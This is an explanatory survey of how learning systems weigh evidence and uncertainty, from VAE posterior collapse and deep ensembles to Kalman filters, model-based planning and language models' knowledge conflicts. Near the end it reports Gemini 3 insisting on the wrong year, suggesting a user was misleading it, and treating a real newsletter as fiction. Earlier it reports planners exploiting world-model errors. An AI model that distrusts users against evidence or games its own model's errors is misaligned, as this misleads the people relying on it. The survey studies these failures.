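Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, proved that in the linear case the KL term, which researchers had usually blamed for posterior collapse, adds no new solutions in which training could get stuck. Collapse can occur even without this term, when a model maximises the exact probability of the data. They recommend letting the model learn the assumed noise variance, σ². Training can get stuck in a collapsed solution when σ² is fixed at a large value, but a model that learns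 σ² can escape by reducing it and learning the missing feature together.

The same threshold appears in more complex networks. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived that collapse is complete when σ² exceeds the data's largest variance in any direction. For a set of small grey images, that variance was 23.78, and the latent state stopped carrying information when σ² reached about that value. Multiplying the KL term by β has the same effect as multiplying σ² by β. For pictures of clothing, with σ² = 1, the predicted threshold was 22.15, and collapse occurred when β reached about 22.

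### Free bits and KL balancing

In a world model the prior is also learned, so training can reduce the divergence either by making the predictor more accurate or by making the encoder discard whatever the predictor did not predict. Early in training the predictor is poor, and an encoder that matches it will lose useful information.

The Dreamer agents, which learn to act using a world model, have two safeguards against this. *MuDreamer* (2024) traces one of them, KL balancing, to the second version, DreamerV2. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced DreamerV3, describes the current form. It calculates the divergence twice:

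dynamics loss = KL(sg(posterior) ‖ prior), with a weight of 1

representation loss = KL(posterior ‖ sg(prior)), with a weight of 0.1

As in β-NLL, sg stops the gradient, so the dynamics loss trains only the predictor and the representation loss trains only the encoder. The dynamics loss pulls the predictor towards the observed state ten times as strongly as the representation loss pulls the encoder towards the prediction.

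The other safeguard, free bits, ignores small divergences. DreamerV3 replaces either loss with 1 whenever it falls below 1 nat (a unit of information based on natural logarithms). A constant has no gradient, so a divergence this small changes neither the encoder nor the predictor. If the encoder is certain that a door is open and the predictor gave this a probability of 50%, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and neither loss has any effect. If the predictor gave it 1%, the divergence is 4.6 nats and both losses apply. In this example, the 1-nat limit corresponds to a predicted probability of about 37%.

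Free bits and a small representation loss each make up for a weakness in the other. Earlier world models needed a different KL weight depending on image complexity, because a strong pull removed important details in some environments, while a weak one kept irrelevant details that were hard to predict. Combining the two safeguards let DreamerV3 use the same settings in every environment. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) still uses both KL terms and the one-nat limit in its comparison of three Dreamer variants.

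Free bits also stop the predictor from learning from errors below the limit. If the door is always open and the predictor gives this a probability of 50%, the dynamics loss will not correct that estimate. Lucas and colleagues also note reports that free bits can make variational autoencoders less stable to train. They tested another common remedy, gradually raising the KL penalty from zero to full strength, and found that the posterior usually collapsed again once the full penalty was in place.

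## Uncertainty estimates that are too narrow

Engineers choose the variances in a Kalman filter, but a neural network has to estimate its own uncertainty, and the usual methods often underestimate it. They generally underestimate it most for inputs unlike the training data, where the network has the most to learn from new evidence.

### Two kinds of uncertainty in an ensemble

A deep ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same task separately, each from different random starting parameters. For a given input, each network predicts a mean and a noise variance, usually after training with the Gaussian loss described earlier. The law of total variance combines their predictions:

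total variance = average of the noise variances + variance of the means

The average noise variance estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The variance of the means measures how much the networks' predictions differ, and it estimates epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data could reduce.

Both kinds make a forecast less certain, but assumed noise lowers the gain of the next update, while model uncertainty raises it. If the next observation is as noisy as the networks predict, the gain is

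K = epistemic variance / (epistemic variance + aleatoric variance)

With a total variance of 0.515, the gain is 0.03 if noise accounts for 0.5 and model uncertainty for 0.015, but 0.97 if those amounts are reversed. A forecast with the right total variance can therefore still lead to the wrong update if it divides that variance incorrectly between the two.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

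Suppose five models predict 9.8, 10.0, 10.1, 10.0 and 10.1 for the same quantity. Their average is 10 and their sample variance is 0.015. A sensor with a noise variance of 0.5 then reads 12. If the system uses the models' disagreement as the variance of its estimate, the gain is 0.015/0.515, or about 0.03, and the estimate moves only to about 10.06. But if the models share a bias that makes the true error variance 2, the gain should be 2/2.5 = 0.8, and the estimate should move to 11.6.

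Disagreement between models can't reveal a bias they share, because the bias cancels out when their predictions are compared. Adding more models doesn't help, since averaging shrinks only the part of the error that differs between them. If each model's error has variance 2 and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the expected sample variance of the predictions is 2(1 − ρ). A sample variance of 0.015 then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.99, and at that correlation the average of five models is barely more accurate than a single model.

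Agreement between models would be good evidence that their errors were small if those errors were independent. Five models with independent Gaussian errors of variance 2 would agree this closely only about once in 9,000 trials, so close agreement would suggest that the errors were much smaller. But networks with the same design, training data and regularisation tend to make the same mistakes, so they may agree even when they are wrong.

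*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) demonstrates the problem with an ensemble of ten networks and a simulated curve. The left side of the curve oscillates rapidly with almost no noise, while the right side is smooth but noisy. Regularisation stopped the networks from fitting the oscillations. In that region the ensemble estimated high noise and low model uncertainty, although there was hardly any noise and the predictions were wrong. The predicted variance included the networks' systematic error, which therefore appeared as noise.

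The same thing could happen to the five models above. If their predicted noise variance absorbs the shared error, it becomes 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. The total variance of 2.515 is then almost exactly right, so the forecasts look well calibrated. But the gain falls to 0.015/2.515, or about 0.006, and the reading of 12 moves the estimate only to 10.01.

Deep ensembles also leave out some of the uncertainty from limited data. The networks usually train on the same dataset, so their disagreement doesn't show how the predictions would have changed with a different sample. To measure this, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets from their simulation and trained ten networks on each. Predictions varied more across these 200 networks than within a deep ensemble. The other methods they tested also underestimated the variation, including ensembles that train each network on a different resample of the data.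 Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds.

### Laplace and variational approximations

Bayesian methods estimate the posterior distribution over a network's parameters. Computing this distribution exactly is impractical for a large network, so researchers use approximations.

The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network and treats its parameters as the most probable ones. It measures how sharply the log posterior curves at that point and fits a Gaussian with the same curvature. For a single parameter with curvature h, the Gaussian's variance is 1/h. If the network's output changes by g for each unit change in the parameter, a straight-line approximation gives the output a variance of g²/h, which is 0.04 when h = 100 and g = 2. According to *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026), Foong and colleagues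 proposed this linearised version in 2019 because the original method fitted the data badly.

A Laplace approximation can be too narrow because it describes only one peak of the posterior. Suppose parameter values of −1 and +1 explain the data equally well, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each. The approximation gives a variance of 0.01, but the true variance is 1.01. Simplifications that reduce the method's computation can also cause overconfidence. *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (2026) points out that common ones discard some of the curvature and assign zero variance to the corresponding directions. If a system used the result as its prior, its gain in those directions would be zero.

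Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions and finds the member closest to the posterior, as measured by KL divergence. The usual mean-field version assumes the parameters are independent. If two parameters have posterior variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the closest independent Gaussian gives each a variance of only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

The high correlation means that the training data determined the difference between the two parameters well but their sum poorly. The true variance is 0.2 for a prediction that depends on the difference and 3.8 for one that depends on the sum, but the approximation gives 0.38 for both. With a noise variance of 0.5, the approximation's gain is 0.43 in both cases, when it should be 0.29 for the difference and 0.88 for the sum. The approximation therefore gives too much weight to new evidence about inputs like those in the training data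 and too little to evidence about unfamiliar ones. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) examines the cases in which the approximation is too wide.

### Evidential methods

Ensembles multiply the computation needed for training and prediction by the number of networks. Evidential methods use a single network that outputs a distribution over possible predictions. For a yes-or-no question, the output can be two counts, like those used earlier to describe beliefs about a coin. Counts of 81 and 21 give a probability of about 0.79, with the same certainty as an estimate from 100 observations and a uniform prior.

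However, the network doesn't count observations. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that many of these methods train the network towards a target that doesn't depend on the amount of data. With a uniform prior and a true probability p, the target counts are 1 + νp and 1 + ν(1 − p), where ν is a setting the developer chooses. With ν = 100 and p = 0.8, the targets are 81 and 21 whether the network has seen 50 relevant examples or 5 million. A network that matches them has a belief weight that is too high after 50 examples and far too low after 5 million. Shen and colleagues argue that these methods are better at detecting unfamiliar inputs than at measuring uncertainty.

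In recent tests, some uncertainty estimates were too narrow and others were too wide. In *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), evidential intervals that should have contained 90% of the true values contained between 41% and 81% on several molecular datasets. *EPIC* (2026) applied an evidential network to 79,020 crystal structures. The average error rose steadily with the reported uncertainty, but the reported uncertainty was too large for the most unusual structures.

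### Tests under distribution shift

Distribution shift occurs when a system meets inputs or conditions that differ from those in its training data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods of estimating uncertainty on seven engineering datasets. Under a partial shift, the test data overlapped the training data but contained more examples from one end of the range. Under a severe shift, the methods had to predict beyond their training data or cope with a new engine fault or season. One such task was to estimate the strength of concrete older than any in the training data.

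The table shows how often each method's 95% intervals contained the true value. It includes Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and measures how much its predictions vary. It also includes Gaussian processes, which predict from similar training examples and give wider intervals for inputs further from those examples.

| Method | No shift | Partial shift | Severe shift | Interval width under severe shift, as a share of the target's range |
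|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% | 31% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Variational network | 96% | 90% | 54% | 29% |

The Gaussian process did best under severe shift partly because its intervals were very wide. On one dataset, the intervals from its default setting covered every true value but were twice as wide as the target's whole range, too wide to be useful to an engineer.

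The deep ensemble's intervals were usually wider where its errors were larger, but not by enough. If errors are Gaussian, a 95% interval that covers only 60% of cases implies an error variance about 5.4 times the reported one. If half the reported variance was noise, and the noise estimate was correct, the system would use a gain of 0.5 when it should use about 0.91. These figures are only a rough guide, because coverage differed greatly between datasets. Lawal and colleagues explain that the networks they used extend their predictions in straight lines beyond the training data, so the networks' disagreement grows there only if the lines happen to diverge.

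Disagreement does grow in some cases. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts, found that ensembles outperformed single networks by more as the climate moved further from the training data, which suggests that the ensembles' members disagreed more. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), a shift in the data sharply raised epistemic uncertainty on a Californian housing dataset but hardly changed it on a diabetes dataset.

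A shift can also go unnoticed when the inputs look familiar. Lawal and colleagues trained models to correct a cheap air-quality sensor using data from before December, then tested them over the winter. Almost every individual input stayed within its earlier range, but the relationship between the sensor's signals and the true pollution level had changed. The deep ensemble's coverage fell to between 77% and 84% from December to March. Its coverage on held-out data from earlier months had shown no sign of the problem.

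This benchmark didn't include Laplace or evidential methods. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods, including both of these, on 10,000 images, each labeled by about 50 people. The spread of labels showed which images were ambiguous, so the researchers could calculate a network's regret, the part of its error that a perfect predictor would avoid. They tested whether each method's epistemic uncertainty was higher for unfamiliar images and for images with more regret.

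| Method | Chance of ranking an unfamiliar image above a familiar one | Error in ordering images by regret (0 = ideal, 1 = random) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Laplace, last layer only | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Evidential | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Variational | 0.83 | 0.18 |

The Laplace approximation was good at detecting unfamiliar images but hardly better than chance at finding the network's avoidable mistakes. Regret in this table counts only wrong labels. When Paplhám and colleagues measured regret with the squared error of the probabilities instead, the evidential method fell to 13th of the 14.

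Neither column measures whether the uncertainty is the right size. Multiplying every epistemic variance by ten would leave both scores unchanged but could raise the gain from 0.1 to more than 0.5. *Evidential Deep Regression for Universal Density Functional Theory Hamiltonian Models* (2026) reports that one evidential network ranked its errors about as well as an ensemble of four, but this result doesn't show whether the network's uncertainty is the right size either.

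### When every available model is wrong

An exact Bayesian calculation can still produce an overconfident result, because it compares only the models someone has included. If none of them describes the data correctly, statisticians call the set misspecified. As data accumulate, the posterior normally concentrates on the best of these models, even if that model is poor.

Suppose the true relationship is y = x², the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the system can fit only straight lines. With plenty of data, the best line is y = x − 1/6. It is never off by more than 0.17 within the training range, but at x = 2 it predicts 1.83 when the true value is 4.

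With a flat prior, the posterior variance of the prediction at x = 2 after n observations is 28/n times the noise variance, so the gain for the first reading taken there is 28/(n + 28). The table assumes a noise variance of 0.01.

| Training observations | Reported standard deviation at x = 2 | Systematic error at x = 2 | Gain for a reading at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.053 | 2.17 | 0.22 |
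| 1,000 | 0.017 | 2.17 | 0.027 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 2.17 | 0.003 |

The gain falls roughly as 1/n, while the error stays the same. The reading has a typical error of only 0.1, so the prediction at x = 2 should move almost all the way to it. More data from the original range would make the system respond even less. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) contrasts this with a badly chosen prior, whose influence fades as data accumulate.

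*Comment on* (2025) cites a 2012 proof by Kleijn and van der Vaart that misspecification can make a posterior too wide as well as too narrow. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) proposes choosing a distribution over models by how well their combined predictions match the data. If no single model is adequate, this distribution settles on a spread of models instead of shrinking to one.

### Tempered posteriors

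Another remedy is to change how much the data count. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^(1/T)

*The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) notes that with Gaussian noise, tempering the likelihood at temperature T is the same as multiplying the assumed noise variance by T. 100 observations therefore count as 10 at T = 10 and as 200 at T = 0.5.

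The argument for a temperature above 1 is that a misspecified model learns less from each observation than its equations imply. Grünwald and van Ommen showed in 2017 that ordinary Bayesian inference can fail to find the best model in a misspecified linear problem, even with unlimited data. They proposed giving the likelihood less weight. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (2026) applies this approach, called tempering, to systems that choose which experiment to run next.

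In the straight-line example with 1,000 observations, a temperature of 100 would raise the gain at x = 2 from 0.027 to 0.74 if the new reading keeps its full weight. If the system also tempers the new reading, the gain returns to 0.027, because it depends only on the ratio of the two variances. Tempering therefore corrects underweighting here only if it discounts the old data relative to the new. Tempering also can't make the line curve, and a high temperature increases the influence of an informative prior. The best temperature depends on how wrong the model is, which is usually unknown.

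Some researchers lower the temperature instead. A cold posterior raises both the prior and the likelihood to the power 1/T, where the temperature T is below 1, so a temperature of 0.5 halves the variance of a Gaussian posterior. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that agents learning simple video games with Bayesian networks scored higher at lower temperatures. This is surprising because a cold posterior is designed to understate uncertainty.

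Two possible explanations are that the original prior was poor and that cooling compensates for errors in the approximation. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* shows that a suitable low temperature can make mean-field predictions match the exact ones in a Gaussian model. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* proves that in very wide linear networks, the mean-field approximation reverts to the prior and the data have no effect, so giving the data more weight could help. But if cooling works by correcting a particular approximation, the same temperature may make a more accurate posterior overconfident. *Priors Matter* also cites a proof that tempering does not affect the quality of predictions under certain conditions, including a large sample.

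### Small ensembles in Kalman filters

Weather models track far too many quantities for a computer to store the full covariance matrix that a Kalman filter needs. An ensemble Kalman filter instead runs a few dozen simulations from slightly different starting points and estimates the forecast variance from their spread. Unlike deep ensembles, it uses the spread directly to calculate the gain. The filter tends to underestimate the forecast variance when the ensemble is small.

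An ensemble of N simulations can vary in at most N − 1 independent directions. With 50 simulations of a million quantities, the estimated variance is zero in all but 49 directions. The gain in the other directions is therefore zero, however wrong the forecast is.

Random errors in the estimated variance also make the filter overconfident on average. Suppose the true forecast variance and the noise variance are both 1, so the variance after an update should be 0.5. A small ensemble might estimate the forecast variance as 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, which is correct on average. Errors of this size are typical of an ensemble of about nine simulations. The calculated variance after the update is then 0.33 or 0.6, which averages 0.47 instead of 0.5. High estimates don't fully offset low ones because the updated variance is P/(P + 1), where P is the estimated forecast variance, and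 this rises more slowly as P grows. *Performance of Ensemble Kalman filters in large dimensions* (2016) identifies the same cause when the filter estimates many quantities at once.

*The Ensemble Kalman Filter* (2017) describes a further problem called inbreeding. The filter calculates its gain from the same simulations that it then corrects, so the simulations become more dependent on one another with every update.

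These errors accumulate because each forecast starts from the previous update. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) explains that they can eventually lead to divergence, as in the filter that assumed no change. Operators usually counter this by inflating the forecast variance. Variances can also grow too large where observations are scarce, and *Controlling overestimation of error covariance in ensemble Kalman filters with sparse observations* (2011) proposes a way to limit them.

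### Planning with an overconfident model

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent uses a learned world model to plan its actions. The planner searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to select those whose reward the model overestimates, a tendency researchers call model exploitation.

Comparing more plans makes the problem worse. Suppose every plan is worth 10, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 11.5 with ten plans and 13.2 with 1,000, although the chosen plan is still worth only 10. With a realistic uncertainty estimate, the planner could account for the possibility that the extra 3.2 is an error. If the model reports a standard deviation of 0.1, the planner will treat the difference as real.

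Two earlier systems used ensembles to reduce this risk. PETS (Chua and colleagues, 2018) simulates each plan many times with different networks and chooses the plan with the best average result. It carries out only the first action before planning again. MBPO (Janner and colleagues, 2019) trains the agent on short simulated sequences that start from situations the agent has encountered in the real environment. If each simulated step has a 2% chance of a serious error, a five-step sequence has a 90% chance of avoiding one, compared with 36% for 50 steps. *RENEW* (2026) cites both among methods that need much less real experience than learning without a model, but describes exploitation as the central weakness of planning with learned models.

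Averaging the networks' predictions doesn't remove an error they share. More pessimistic methods have a similar limit. RAMBO-RL, for example, trains its model to make the agent perform as badly as possible within a set of plausible dynamics, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). If that set is too narrow to include the real dynamics, the agent may still choose a plan that fails.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formalizes the problem by calling a model exploitable if it ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another when the real environment would rank them the other way round. The paper proves that, when the set of possible policies is large enough, any model that doesn't rank them all exactly as the real environment does is exploitable, apart from trivial cases. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either. The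 proof doesn't show that a planner will find the misranked pair or that the loss will be large. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a model can avoid reversals above a chosen size.

Recent experiments show how much harm exploiting a model's errors can do. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner called RP1 that was trained inside fixed world models to move a cube with a robot arm. One model, LeWM, predicted that the cube would attach itself to the arm even when the gripper had missed it, and the planner learned to rely on these imaginary grasps. A better search couldn't fix this, because the plans were good according to the model. The researchers instead ran the planner, collected its attempts, retrained the world model on them and then retrained the planner.

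| World model | Tasks | Success before correction | Success after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | Easier | 92.7% | 95.0% |
| LeWM | Harder | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM | Easier | 85.3% | 93.3% |
| PLDM | Harder | 66.6% | 84.8% |

These results come from one round of correction for LeWM and two for PLDM. The method works because failed plans produce large prediction errors in the situations the planner sought out. The agent must fail first, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a road. The researchers still can't say when exploitation will return after a correction.

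*CriticJEPA* (2026) leaves the world model unchanged and limits how the planner uses it. A separate component proposes plans, and the planner uses the model mainly to score them instead of searching freely for the highest score. Any further optimisation makes only short corrections to the proposed plans. This improved control because the planner had fewer chances to find inputs for which the model's predictions were wrongly favourable.

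## Language models: trained knowledge against evidence in the prompt

A language model can answer a question from the knowledge stored in its parameters during training, called parametric knowledge, or from the text in its prompt, such as a user's statement or a document retrieved by a search tool. To measure how much weight a model gives each source, researchers create knowledge conflicts, in which the two sources support different answers, and count how often the model's answer follows each one.

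### The standard test

The researcher first asks a question with no supporting text and records the answer, then asks it again with a passage that supports a different answer. The usual summary over many questions is the memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = memory answers / (memory answers + passage answers)

If a model keeps its original answer 30 times in 100, switches to the passage's answer 60 times and gives another answer 10 times, the ratio is 30/90, or 33%. The context-following rate is the remaining 67%.

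Neither figure is a gain, because the test records only whether the answer changed. Suppose a passage lowers the probability a model gives its original answer from 95% to 55%. The odds fall from 19:1 to about 1.2:1, but the answer stays the same, so the test records no effect.

### Early results

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues swapped names in otherwise unchanged passages. One altered passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered that the country had fought Germany. The researchers counted only questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage. Models fine-tuned on search queries kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, and models fine-tuned on news questions kept it up to 75% of the time. On questions from the training data, the memorisation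 ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

Models also relied more on memory when they had been trained with less relevant passages. This makes sense when passages often lack the answer, but the models still did it in tests where the passage always contained an answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that models rarely gave memorised answers in its own setting, but warned that this would not hold with poorer retrieval or models that store more knowledge.

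Swapping a name in a passage can leave clues that contradict the new answer. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a passage that makes London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument. They instead had ChatGPT write a whole new passage for each false answer. A separate model checked that the passage supported that answer, and they dropped questions on which the tested model's own answer was unstable. On PopQA, a set of factual questions drawn from Wikidata, ChatGPT followed the passage contradicting its own answer about 96% of the time when the prompt contained no other evidence. GPT-4 did so 91% of the time and Google's PaLM2 84%.

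The results changed when the models also saw a passage supporting their original answer. With one passage on each side, ChatGPT kept its answer 43% of the time and GPT-4 65%. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but some preference for the original answer is correct under Bayes' rule, because two equally credible passages cancel out and leave a model with its prior belief. Adding one supporting passage to the opposing ones also raised the share of answers GPT-4 kept from 9% to 50%. This is harder to justify, because the model had written that kind of passage itself from memory and it contained little new evidence, although nothing in the prompt revealed where it came from.

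### Which conditions decide the outcome

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that earlier studies disagreed partly because they tested different situations. A model may see only a document that contradicts its trained knowledge, may have already committed to an answer, or may have instructions that specify which source to use. The study tested all three situations on five models, using nearly 10,000 calls.

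The 450 questions came from PopQA and fell into three equal groups by how many views the subject's Wikipedia page receives, a rough guide to how often the subject appeared in training. Each contradiction was a single confident sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. To create a prior commitment, Jeripity Venkata placed the model's own answer in the conversation as its previous turn, then presented the false sentence as a new source that disagreed. In a separate test on 100 questions, Jeripity Venkata instructed the models either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge.

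The table shows how often each model followed the false sentence.

| Model | Sentence alone | After answering, obscure subjects | After answering, well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |

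When the instructions were to use only the document, all five models followed it practically every time. The instructions had a larger effect than anything else in the study. Gemini hardly ever defended an answer it had already given, yet it usually ignored the false sentence when told to. DeepSeek did nearly the reverse. (About a quarter of DeepSeek's replies after a prior answer named neither candidate, so its low figures there partly reflect hedging.)

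Once a model had answered, its certainty also affected how often it followed the false sentence. Each 2.7-fold increase in page views lowered the odds by 31% to 40%, which is the right direction because a belief based on more evidence should move less. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98% of the time when the user's message only reported its earlier answer, but 84% of the time when that answer appeared as its own previous turn.

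The five models had answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so many of these conflicts were between a false sentence and a wrong or weak memory. Jeripity Venkata also attributes the difference between Longpre and colleagues' results and Xie and colleagues' results to the coherence of the passages, but the 2026 experiments did not vary coherence.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) varied the coherence of the evidence in the prompt for 31 smaller models, with up to 32 billion parameters. The initial prompts stated a false capital for a country and then asked for the capital. Replacing the false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model follow the prompt's claim more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. Coherence may not explain the whole increase, because in one older model, inserting an unrelated paragraph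 about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate from 29% to 93%. In newer models, the same paragraph often lowered the rate.

The wording of a prompt can matter more than its content. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rephrasing the question changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. The largest change was between a plain question and an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, expressed 3,462 false claims in 19 ways each and analysed 16 models. They used only facts that a model had confirmed when the false claim was absent, and they asked about both the true and the false answer because some models tend to answer "no" to everything.

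Some of the differences made sense. Models were less likely to accept a claim hedged with "might" or attributed to the user's brother, and more likely to accept one attributed to an authority. But they were also unusually likely to accept claims phrased as if to a child or introduced with "suppose that", neither of which adds evidence.

Both studies found that larger models usually rely more on memory, with exceptions in some model families. How often a fact appears in training has a less consistent effect. Fouilhé and colleagues found the expected pattern in 17 of their 31 models but no relationship in Qwen3-32B, the largest. They suggest that a model trained on 36 trillion tokens may store even rare facts firmly, or that their measure of frequency doesn't match its training data. Further training after the initial stage reduced reliance on memory by 13 percentage points on average in Qwen3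 models but raised it by 21 in the instruction-tuned Ministral models.

### How the network combines the two sources

A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer adds to a running total from which the model computes scores for the next word. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so they can copy a name from a document to the place where the answer begins. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately. Many researchers think they store much of a model's factual knowledge, but the evidence is mixed. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that removing most of the feed-forward units her group examined hardly changed the predictions.

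As a simplified example, suppose attention heads add 5 to the score of the document's answer and stored knowledge adds 4 to the score of the original answer. The model then gives the document's answer a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. If a later feed-forward layer adds another 2 to the original answer's score, the probability of the document's answer falls to about 27%.

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) ranked attention heads by how strongly they affected the model's remembered answer and the document's answer. It called the top 5% in each ranking "memory heads" and "context heads", respectively, and located the conflict where their outputs combine. According to *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026), removing selected heads shifted models towards either their trained knowledge or the prompt. The paper also describes work by Minder and others, who found a single direction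 in one layer that controlled how much a model used its context.

Jeripity Venkata cites 2025 experiments by Sun and others in which copying heads stopped using the document's information while the model was writing, and feed-forward layers overwrote that information with stored facts. Either failure would cause the model to underweight the document.

However, according to Fouilhé and colleagues, Li and others, who created the 2025 knowledge-conflict dataset ParaConflict, found that memory heads and context heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Switching off a head because it favours memory in one type of prompt may therefore have the wrong effect in another. The effect of altering several heads together also isn't the sum of their separate effects.

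Later layers seem to matter most. In the experiments on capitals, the scores of the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which studies contradictory facts within a model's own memory, also found most of the influential heads in the final layers. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes an earlier step, in which a signal indicates whether the prompt contains anything worth reading. The paper offers this only as a possible explanation for how models handle conflicts. If the signal works this way, it would resemble the gate on a navigation filter.

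### Graders that overrule the reference

When a language model's trained knowledge conflicts with its prompt, it is usually debatable which the model should follow. Grading against a reference answer is an exception. Developers often have one model grade another's answers this way, and the grader should then follow the reference even when it contradicts the grader's trained knowledge.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and tested 13 graders. Each false reference was either a random answer of the same type or a plausible mistake. For each question, they wrote one candidate answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the false one. The table shows how often five of the graders were right on a set of science questions.

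| Grader | Original reference | Random false reference | Plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 78.8% |

When the reference is false, a grader that rejected every answer would score 50%, and one that relied entirely on its own correct knowledge would score 0%. The graders lost most of their accuracy by rejecting answers that matched the false reference. Llama scored 36.2%, so it must also have accepted at least 27% of the answers that contradicted the reference.

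The graders could do the task, since their accuracy hardly fell when the false reference matched the wrong answer a grader would have given itself. With random references, firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop in accuracy from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points. Step-by-step reasoning helped slightly when the false reference was plausible. GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than 3 points on all four sets of questions, so not all graders have this fault.

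Lee and colleagues found that graders resisted most on facts that never change and least on facts that change quickly, which suggests that firmly stored knowledge is harder to override. In Augenstein's tests with conflicting passages, models instead accepted false claims about unchanging facts more readily than claims about changing ones. The two experiments used different tasks and measures, and nobody has yet reconciled their results.

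### Models that dispute recent events

Some released models have produced replies that deny the current date. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025 and could not get it to accept that the year was 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025) reports that its replies suggested he was trying to mislead it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. Once it could search, its replies accepted the date and included an apology.

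Gemini 3's certainty about the date was unjustified even before Karpathy presented evidence. Developers take months to prepare a model for release, and people use it for months more, so the current date is almost always well after the training data ends. Models can also misjudge when their data ends. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 put its cutoff at April 2024, nine months before the date its developer gives.

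The model may not dispute the date openly. The LessWrong post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes asking Gemini 3 to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events. A summary of its reasoning showed that the model treated the newsletter as fiction set in 2025.

Early in 2026, ChatGPT and the search service Perplexity denied that the United States had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, although news organisations had already reported it. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, which draws on tests by Brian Barrett of Wired, reports that Claude and Google did not make this mistake. An unsupported claim about such an unlikely event deserves some doubt, but ChatGPT and Perplexity should have checked the news before answering. A few hours later ChatGPT no longer made the mistake. Marcus thinks OpenAI had patched it, though a news search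 the second time would have given the same result.

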